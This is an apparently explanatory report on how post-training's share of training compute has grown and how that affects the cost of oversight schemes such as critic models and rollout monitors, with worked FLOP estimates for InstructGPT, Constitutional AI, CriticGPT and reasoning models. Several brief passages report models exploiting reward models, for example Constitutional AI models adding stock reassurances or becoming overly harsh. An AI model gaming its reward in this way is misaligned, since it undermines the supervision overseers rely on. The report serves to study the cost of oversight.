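# Post-training compute as a rising share of total training compute, and what it means for the cost of oversight

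## What post-training is and how its share of compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens long. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour and skills, such as how it answers a question, what it refuses, and how it works through a proof or repairs a program.

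Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI. Some developers have since reported post-training runs that used as much compute as pretraining, or more. The shift matters for supervising models more closely during training, because most ways of doing so add work to post-training rather than pretraining. How much they add to the total depends on the size of post-training, which varies a good deal with the unit used and what is counted.

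### The stages, and one step of reinforcement learning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example answers, and the developer trains the network to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining but on far less text. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

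Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the whole training sequence at small scale, using chess instead of language. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on moves from human games, then fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, each listing possible continuations followed by the best one. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if every move a model played matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

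In each step of reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, first generates rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, usually several per prompt. In the chess runs, one step used 256 prompts with eight rollouts each. A grader then gives every rollout a reward. The grader may be a rule, a suite of tests, a prompted language model or a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. Rewards are called verifiable when the grader checks the answer against a known solution or runs tests. The training software then updates the policy, raising the probability of rollouts that did better than expected and lowering it for those that did worse. The updated policy generates the next batch.

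Judging whether a rollout did "better than expected" requires a baseline, and methods differ in how they get one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, so it needs no value model, as Li, Wang and colleagues explain in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). The choice affects how much compute training uses, because a value model needs its own passes.

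### Counting operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and most counts rely on two rules of thumb. A model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP to read or generate a token (one multiplication and one addition per parameter). Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP: 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count toward N.

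Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning therefore take 6N FLOPs per token. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the policy must generate each rollout (2N) before training on it (6N). *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the resulting figure of 8N. Many recipes also penalise the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Running each rollout through that copy takes another 2N, so Shen and colleagues count 10N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 12N for software that makes another pass before the update to recompute the probabilities the policy assigned to its tokens.

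A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters is pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Reinforcement learning then uses 1 trillion rollout tokens at 8N FLOP per token, or 8 × 10²² FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning is left out because it is too small to matter. The post-training ratio, which is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute, is one third. The post-training share, written s in the rest of this report, is post-training compute divided by the sum of the two, which is 8/32, or 25 percent. A ratio of 1 would be a share of 50 percent, so it matters which of the two a developer is quoting.

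The same run's post-training share is 29 percent at 10N and 33 percent at 12N. The choice of convention mattered little when it could only change post-training's share from 1 percent of the total to 1.5 percent. It matters more now, and published estimates do not all follow one convention. In a newsletter on how far reasoning training can scale, Epoch AI applied 6N to the reinforcement learning stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning (14 billion parameters, about 460 million generated tokens) and got 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate those tokens gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

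Discarded rollouts complicate the count further. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, or on none, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, and developers often drop the whole group. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2N FLOPs for every token sampled and another 6N only for tokens that enter an update. A run that discards half its rollouts therefore uses 10N FLOPs for each token it learns from, excluding any reference model. The rules of thumb also leave out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes it by making the compute per token depend on the combined length of prompt and response. The difference may be noticeable for a small model generating very long rollouts.

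### Why GPU-hours and dollars give other shares

Developers often publish chip time instead of FLOP. Converting chip time to FLOP requires the utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100 chips for the reinforcement learning stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI converted this to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 30 percent utilisation. Large training runs tend to reach 30 to 40 percent, but Epoch added that reinforcement learning might differ, and there are good reasons to think it does.

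Pretraining can process all the tokens of a long passage at once because the text already exists. Generation produces them one after another, and at each step the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, whether it is extending one rollout or hundreds. With few rollouts in progress, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Li and colleagues found that making the PPO batch four times larger on the same hardware raised generation throughput by up to 2.29 times, because each fetch then served more rollouts. Uneven rollout lengths also leave chips idle, because in a synchronous system the update cannot begin until the longest rollout is done. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a step in which the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase.

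By the FLOP rule, generation is a quarter of the work of reinforcement learning (2N out of 8N). Measured by the clock it is far more:

- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed the first 60 steps of a GRPO run on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B. Generation took 49 percent of step time on one workload and 58 percent on another with longer reasoning.
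- *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) puts it at 65 to 72 percent.
- *History Rhymes* has 84 percent for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 percent once the limit rose to 32,000 or more.

With these timings, we can roughly convert the invented model's FLOP into GPU-hours. Its updates take 6 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of pretraining's total, so they also take a quarter of its chip time if they run equally efficiently. If generation fills half of every step, the whole reinforcement learning run takes twice as long as its updates, or half as long as pretraining, which makes its share of GPU-hours one third. The table repeats the calculation with the measured values, assuming every chip stays reserved throughout.

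| Source of the timing | Generation as part of step time | Post-training share in GPU-hours, where the share in FLOP is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | 49–58% | 33–37% |
| *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* | 65–72% | 42–47% |
| *History Rhymes*, responses up to 16,000 tokens | 84–91% | 61–74% |

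The spread is too wide to convert a GPU-hour share into FLOP without knowing the system. Developers who overlap generation with updating, or who pack more rollouts onto each chip, will have a lower figure. The figure also depends on the software. Speculative decoding, in which a cheap method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, made whole training steps 1.41 and 1.35 times faster in the two settings of the 2026 paper on that technique, with no visible effect on what the model learned. Adopting it reduces GPU-hours but not the number of operations.

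Post-training's share is the same in dollars as in GPU-hours when pre-training and post-training use the same chips at the same hourly price. The shares differ when a developer generates rollouts on older or cheaper hardware, or when the budget also covers the people who write problems and grade answers and the ordinary computers that run test suites. Most of these additional costs belong to post-training, so including them would tend to make its share even higher.

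### What belongs in the count

Even with the unit fixed, developers have to decide where pretraining ends and post-training begins. The most common difficulty is continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of a finished base model on chosen data, such as mathematics or code. Only some developers count it as post-training. If the last tenth of the hypothetical model's pretraining tokens were of this kind, counting them as post-training would raise its post-training share from 25 to 32.5 percent without any change to the training itself.

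Compute is also hard to count when a model trains on text written by other models. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on data generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. The student's compute count then includes 6N per token for training on that text but omits the reinforcement learning that taught the teacher to write it. Epoch AI leaves open whether a small model's training compute should include the training of a larger model that supplied its data. Its own figures cover only the final training run and exclude failed runs and experiments, which together might use far more compute than the final run.

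The order of the stages is not fixed either. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal and co-authors pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way and started reinforcement learning from each. From the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2 percent to about 18 percent. This is a best case, because results from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens depended heavily on the random seed, and the paper reports the best of four seeds for them. On the harder MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning alone helped at every checkpoint but never matched supervised fine-tuning. Still, if developers come to alternate the two kinds of training, "post-training" will no longer refer to a distinct period, and one could calculate its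 share of compute only by separating training on rewards from training on next-token prediction.

Legislators who attach duties to compute thresholds have had to settle some of these questions. California's SB 53 (2025), which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute has no rule for synthetic data, failed experiments or reward models.

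The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, even if some of the data is discarded, so a provider who generates 100 samples and trains on 10 counts all 100. Providers may leave out evaluations, experiments whose results they discard, the training of a parent model used in distillation, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models and value functions. The guidelines do not mention the compute a reward model uses to score rollouts, but it would seem to count under the general rule.

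Neither text asks for a split between pretraining and post-training. A developer can comply with both and disclose nothing about the share.

### From the share to the price of oversight

Here, an oversight scheme means any addition to training meant to check or improve the supervision of the model, such as a second model that criticises the policy's answers or a monitor that reads its rollouts. Whether developers would pay for one is a question of what Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called training competitiveness, meaning whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing its whole lead. He distinguished this from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system is good enough for the uses people want it for, and a proposal can have either without the other. *Conditioning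 Predictive Models* (2023) later renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness" and linked competitiveness in general to the alignment tax, the extra cost of building a system safely.

Hubinger worried that reinforcement learning might be too expensive to compete with plain language modelling, because collecting new data from the policy is laborious and the policy learns slowly from it. He also recognised that this concern would no longer apply if powerful systems needed reinforcement learning anyway. Developers now use it at scale to make models more capable, so the fair comparison for an oversight scheme is between post-training with the scheme and post-training without it. The cost factor, k, is the first cost divided by the second. A scheme that raises the cost of post-training by 50% has k = 1.5.

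The effect on the whole bill follows in two lines. Let A be the cost of pretraining and B the cost of post-training before anyone adds the scheme, so that s = B/(A + B). With the scheme the total goes from A + B to A + kB, and the relative increase is

(A + kB − A − B) / (A + B) = (k − 1) × B/(A + B) = s(k − 1).

For the invented model, with s at 25 percent, a scheme with k = 1.5 raises the total cost of training by 12.5 percent.

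The formula assumes that the scheme leaves pretraining unchanged and that k covers everything the scheme changes within post-training, including any extra steps the policy needs to reach the same skill. Both s and k must also be in the same unit. A model that writes long criticisms of each rollout adds mostly generation, which takes more chip time than you would expect from its FLOP. Both k and s will therefore usually be higher in GPU-hours than in FLOP, so the scheme adds proportionally more to total training when measured in chip time. Chip time is also the better guide to training competitiveness, because a lead over rivals is measured in months.

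## 2017 to mid-2024: feedback training at one or two percent of pretraining

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody can write a formula that scores any answer to any request. In 2017, Paul Christiano and co-authors instead asked people which of two attempts they preferred, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and used its scores as the reward. They tried the method on Atari games and simple simulated robots. Daniel Ziegler and co-authors applied it to language models in 2019 to make them continue text in a particular style, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and co-authors used it to train models to summarise text. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

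Over the next four years, developers extended RLHF to general-purpose assistants and added more models to help with grading. The published figures suggest this used very little compute compared with pretraining, but developers were already looking for ways to reduce it.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied RLHF to whatever its customers typed in. The result was InstructGPT, a family of models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, made by post-training versions of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

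1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by the models. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. PPO trained the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

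The reward model is a language model whose last layer gives a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. For a prompt x, let y₁ be the answer a contractor preferred and y₂ the one ranked lower. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 such comparisons. Treating each comparison as a separate example would have sent the same answer through the model up to eight times, so OpenAI processed all the comparisons for a prompt together, with one pass per answer. This saved compute and also stopped the reward model from overfitting.

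In a cross-validation test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by other contractors. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so a better reward model probably could not have been much more accurate on this data.

OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower error on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, and Ouyang and colleagues write that using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In preliminary experiments, the small reward model produced equally strong policies.

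### The compute, and what it paid for

The paper measures compute in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Post-training therefore used 64.9 petaflop/s-days, or 1.75 percent of the total.

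That slightly overstates the share, because the 4.9 figure appears to come from a 16-epoch supervised run that OpenAI used as a baseline. The reinforcement learning started from a shorter, two-epoch run. Counting only the reinforcement learning, the share is 1.6 percent.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to more pretraining. After PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing ordinary next-token training into the PPO updates, with eight pretraining examples for each of the run's roughly 256,000 rollouts. If each example filled the model's context of roughly 2,000 tokens, the examples came to about 4.2 billion tokens. At 6N FLOP per token, training on them took 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 51 petaflop/s-days.

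On this estimate, generating answers, scoring them and learning from them took only about 9 petaflop/s-days, a quarter of one percent of GPT-3's pretraining compute. The extra pretraining used to limit the damage to benchmark performance took more than five times as much. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model needed less compute, but it lowered the reward and never fully restored performance on two of the benchmarks. Even with the extra pretraining, the model still trailed GPT-3 on some benchmarks.

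Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the cost of making models more aligned was modest relative to pretraining. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. In 85 percent of comparisons, they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, and the figure was 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for the requests OpenAI's customers were sending, investing more in aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

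The evidence for this is good, but it concerns a fairly undemanding kind of alignment. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, and the models mostly did as they were told, even when that could cause harm. When explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money, and better supervision might have cost more. Some of the savings were also in people's time, which a FLOP count leaves out. Ouyang and colleagues limited their claim about cost-effectiveness to "right now", and it depended on how large pretraining and feedback training were in 2022.

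### One step of PPO and its four models

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran for about 500 steps. In each step, the policy generated answers of up to about 1,000 tokens to 512 prompts, and three other models then processed those answers.

The reward model scored each finished answer. The reference model computed how probable each token would have been before reinforcement learning. The training software used the difference to adjust the reward to

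r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the probability the policy gives to the answer, π₀ is the reference model's probability, and β was 0.02. An answer that the policy now finds far more likely than the reference model does must therefore earn a higher score to be worth the penalty. This matters because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it was trained on, and a policy that drifts far enough will find answers it overrates.

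The value model predicted, at each token, the reward still to come. If it predicted 0.2 halfway through an answer that eventually earned 0.9, the second half had gone better than predicted, and training would make the tokens in that half more likely. This let PPO give different credit to different parts of an answer, even though the reward model scored only the whole.

The software then split the 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and updated the policy once on each group. PPO limits the size of these updates. Once a token's probability has moved about 20 percent in the favourable direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The software also updated the value model to bring its predictions closer to the rewards the answers had received.

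We count compute with the same rules of thumb as before, 2N FLOP to read or generate a token and 6N to train on it. The last column uses InstructGPT's sizes, where N is the policy's 175 billion parameters and the reward and value models have 6 billion each.

| Model | Work on each token | FLOP if all four models have N parameters | FLOP with InstructGPT's sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | generate, then train | 8N | 8N |
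| Reference model | read | 2N | 2N |
| Reward model | read | 2N | 0.07N |
| Value model | read, then train | 8N | 0.27N |
| Total | | 20N | 10.3N |

With four models of equal size, the policy's generation and training take only 8N of the 20N. The value model takes as much as the policy, which helps explain why developers later looked for methods that don't need one. The reward model takes much less compute because it only reads each answer once. Running four models also takes more memory, which FLOP don't measure. All four have to fit on the chips, and the value model needs extra room for its training state.

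OpenAI's use of small reward and value models nearly halved the compute per token in reinforcement learning. Full-size models would have raised reinforcement learning compute from 9 petaflop/s-days to about 17, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings would have added up to 7 more. The combined increase of about 15 petaflop/s-days would have raised post-training compute by nearly a quarter and total training compute by 0.4 percent. OpenAI said it was concerned about PPO's compute requirements, so it seems to have judged the compute for these models against post-training compute rather than the total.

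### Constitutional AI: a model's judgments in place of human labels

Human feedback was slow to collect, and developers had to collect more whenever they changed what they wanted from a model. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant using a model's judgments in place of all human labels for harmfulness. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness and the "constitution" of 16 written principles about harm.

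The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often complies with harmful requests. In the supervised stage, the assistant answers a prompt designed to elicit harmful content. It then follows one instruction, based on a randomly chosen principle, to criticise its answer and another to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. Anthropic repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of which a model had written. It then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

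In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model, the feedback model, received both answers and a principle, and the probabilities it assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" became the label. Anthropic trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was the same as RLHF.

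The feedback model therefore labelled the comparisons only once, before reinforcement learning began. During PPO, the reward model scored the rollouts, using the same compute per token as if people had supplied all the labels. If each comparison ran to 2,000 tokens, including worked examples in the prompt, a 52-billion-parameter feedback model (the size of the paper's main models) would have needed about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than half a petaflop/s-day, to label them all. The supervised stage needed more, because each prompt required an answer, four criticisms and four revisions, for a total of about 1.6 million texts. At 1,000 tokens read or written per text, that stage would have taken about 2 petaflop/s-days. Both figures are rough, but they are tiny compared with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3.

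In Anthropic's tests, crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained with human harm labels, with little loss of helpfulness. The models also explained their objections instead of giving stock refusals. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions, because Anthropic told the crowdworkers who compared the finished models to prefer non-evasive answers, whereas its older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness.

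Some of the extra generation may have been unnecessary. Small models produced less harmful answers when they wrote a criticism before revising than when they revised directly. The criticism step made little difference for large models, and the 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Anthropic kept the criticisms partly because they made the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

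A model can also learn to exploit a reward model built this way. Bai and colleagues found that with too much training, their model became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. They also warned that automating supervision could make the decisions behind it harder to see.

Anthropic had also found that training for harmlessness tended to make a model less helpful, which makes it awkward to express both aims in one score. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's use of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A second reward model as large as the policy would raise the PPO count from 20N to 22N FLOP per token. Meta's pretraining was far larger than GPT-3's. The biggest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters, and *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) gives the training set as 2 trillion tokens,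 so pretraining took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 9,700 petaflop/s-days.

### Reward models that check each step

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. This is a particular problem in mathematics, where a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model at OpenAI. An outcome-supervised model learns to predict whether the final answer is correct, while a process-supervised model learns to predict whether each step is correct.

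Software could check the final answers, but people had to check the steps. Contractors marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first mistake. The resulting training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

OpenAI built the larger reward models from GPT-4 and tested them by having them choose among many solutions to the same problem. The process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems in a 500-problem test set from the MATH benchmark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8 percent over outcome supervision. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, the process-supervised model chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8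 percent for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote among the solutions.

The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, so they could not be compared fairly. Collecting enough human labels for a fairer comparison would have been expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used the large process-supervised model as the labeller. They trained small reward models, whose base models had used about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4, on identical sets of solutions with different kinds of label. Process supervision did better at every size of training set. An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and co-authors had found the two methods about equal on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of step-level data explains why the studies differ, since their own results also show little advantage for process supervision when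 there are few step labels.

More detailed supervision raises the cost of labels but adds almost nothing to the compute needed for grading. One pass over a solution gives a probability for every step, and the product of those probabilities is the solution's score. This takes 2N FLOP per token, the same as a reward model that scores only the result.

OpenAI used compute to make each label more useful. It generated many solutions to each problem and showed contractors the wrong ones that its current reward model rated most highly, because these were certain to contain a mistake the model had missed. In the small-scale experiments, a similar selection method made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones, but it required scoring 1,000 solutions per problem.

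Later researchers removed the human labels. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), Math-Shepherd generates several continuations from each step and counts how many reach the correct answer. If most do, the step is probably sound. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists OmegaPRM, from 2024, as a version that scales up this labelling with tree search.

Labelling this way can take a lot of compute. Suppose a solution has ten steps of equal length and we generate eight continuations after each. The continuations get shorter towards the end, but labelling the solution would still take 36 times as much generation as writing it did. This is manageable when a developer does it once to build a training set for the reward model, but doing it for every rollout in a reinforcement learning run would take far more compute.

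Lightman and colleagues called their result a "negative alignment tax" because the safer form of supervision also performed better. They consider process supervision safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model rewarded only for results may learn to reach them by unsound means. OpenAI never used the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows only that process supervision makes a better grader in mathematics. The researchers left for later work whether it would also produce a better or safer policy.

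### CriticGPT

RLHF works because people usually find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one, but judging gets harder as models improve. By 2024, OpenAI's contractors were missing serious errors in code, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic model, CriticGPT, to help them (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). CriticGPT reads a question and an answer and writes comments on particular passages, pointing out errors. A person then uses the comments when rating the answer.

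To train a critic, the researchers needed code with known bugs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. Contractors could run an existing critic on the altered code, and were asked to make sure it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the program, including their own description. As in RLHF, the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and then used PPO to train the critic.

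CriticGPT also used a search procedure when writing its criticisms. The software forced the model to quote a passage of the answer, generated four possible continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and repeated these steps until it had 28 candidates. It then picked the candidate with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for the number of passages quoted. A larger bonus made the criticisms longer, so they caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms.

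Contractors preferred model-written criticisms to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63 percent of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the libraries involved. CriticGPT invented more bugs than people did, but contractors working with it invented fewer than it did alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

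The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, they asked another person to review the data using its criticism. In 24 percent of these cases, that person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without criticisms, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time. The two figures are not perfectly comparable because the critic had selected the suspicious cases, although finding such cases is a large part of a critic's purpose.

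McAleese and colleagues give compute only in relative terms. CriticGPT took less fine-tuning compute than ChatGPT. They estimate that, without the special training, OpenAI would have needed a model with about 30 times as much pretraining compute to find as many inserted bugs. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it supports the same conclusion as the InstructGPT results, that a little post-training could improve a specific skill as much as a great deal of pretraining.

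Using the critic also takes compute. Suppose OpenAI had run a 175-billion-parameter critic, with the full search, on every answer its contractors ranked for InstructGPT. With nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, 28 candidates per answer and 500 tokens per candidate, the critic would have generated about 4.2 billion tokens. That takes about 17 petaflop/s-days, excluding the passes that read the answers and score the candidates. It would have increased post-training compute by 26 percent and total training compute by less than half a percent. The critic's compute grows with the number of answers people rate, since this kind of critic does not run on every rollout.

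OpenAI did not test whether the critic's help produces a better policy. That would have required running RLHF with and without the critic, which the researchers considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. The programs in the study were also short, so the results provide little evidence about work spread over many files.

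### Llama 3 and the hundred-to-one ratio

Other researchers were trying to remove models from post-training rather than add them. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and co-authors proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO). *InstructionCP* (2024) describes DPO as one of several methods that learn from human preferences without necessarily learning a separate reward function. DPO uses the same kind of loss as the reward model above, but replaces the score r(x, y) with β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). This trains the policy directly to raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of rejected ones, relative to the reference model.

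DPO removes the reward model and the value model from the training loop. For each token of both answers, training the policy takes 6N FLOPs and running the reference model takes 2N, for a total of 8N. The total rises to 10N if a model of the same size first has to generate the answers, compared with 20N for PPO. The ratio is only a guide, because the two methods may use different numbers of tokens. DPO's drawback is that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO keeps generating new answers and scoring them as the policy changes.

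Meta chose DPO for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. We cannot tell how much each reason mattered. At 405 billion parameters, PPO with a full-size reward model and value model would have meant keeping two more networks of that size in memory. Meta evidently cared about how much compute post-training used, even when it was a small part of the total.

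The industry-wide share is less certain. Epoch AI estimates a ratio of 100 to 1 between pretraining and post-training compute, but this is a round number without a published list of models behind it. InstructGPT's published figures give a ratio of 56 to 1, or roughly 260 to 1 if we exclude the pretraining examples mixed into PPO. Since 100 to 1 falls between the two, it seems a reasonable baseline for the period, though one model from 2022 is weak evidence for it.

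Epoch illustrated the ratio with GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, assuming $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. At those prices, an oversight scheme that doubled the cost of post-training would have added $2 million, or about 1 percent of the total.

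## September 2024 to mid-2025: reasoning models and the first large reinforcement learning runs

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It may try one approach, notice a mistake and try another, sometimes over thousands of tokens. OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, but the main addition was reinforcement learning on difficult problems, especially in fields like mathematics and programming where software can check the result.

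Much longer training became practical on problems with checkable answers, because a rule that compares a final answer with a known solution has fewer exploitable flaws than a reward model. The best-documented reasoning run of this period, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lasted 10,400 steps, compared with about 500 for InstructGPT.

### The tenfold increase from o1 to o3

OpenAI published a chart of o1's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, against the compute used to train it. Epoch AI describes the relationship as roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points to the score. People disagree about whether that is a good return.

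OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. Another AIME chart in the o3 livestream plotted both models on the same compute axis and showed that the final version of o3 had used ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters did not explain what the axis measured. If it was total training compute, OpenAI had paid for a pretraining run (or something equally large) ten times the size of the last one. If it was only reinforcement learning compute, the increase might have cost very little.

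Epoch AI thinks the compute axis on the chart almost certainly showed reinforcement learning compute. The first version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it scored around 25 percent on a test that leading models struggled with until late 2024. With that little total training compute, a model would probably have solved almost nothing. If the axis showed total compute, the earlier points would also have to be versions of o1 whose pretraining OpenAI had cut short, which makes little sense. This is an inference from a chart, but it is hard to think of another reading that fits.

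The chart shows how much reinforcement learning compute grew from o1 to o3, but not how much o1 used. Suppose o1's reinforcement learning used 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining. With the same pretraining, o3's would have used 10 percent, making post-training about 9 percent of total training compute. If o1 had started at 10 percent, o3's reinforcement learning would have matched pretraining, and the share would be 50 percent. OpenAI has not released anything that shows which case is closer to the truth.

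Epoch therefore looked for a comparable model with published details and chose DeepSeek's R1, which had similar benchmark scores to o1. The comparison is rough because OpenAI charged far more for o1 than DeepSeek did for R1, which suggests o1 is a larger model, and because nobody outside the two companies knows how efficiently each trained its model.

### DeepSeek-V3: 5,000 GPU-hours out of 2.79 million

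R1 started from an earlier DeepSeek model called V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and published the cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | GPU-hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
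| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

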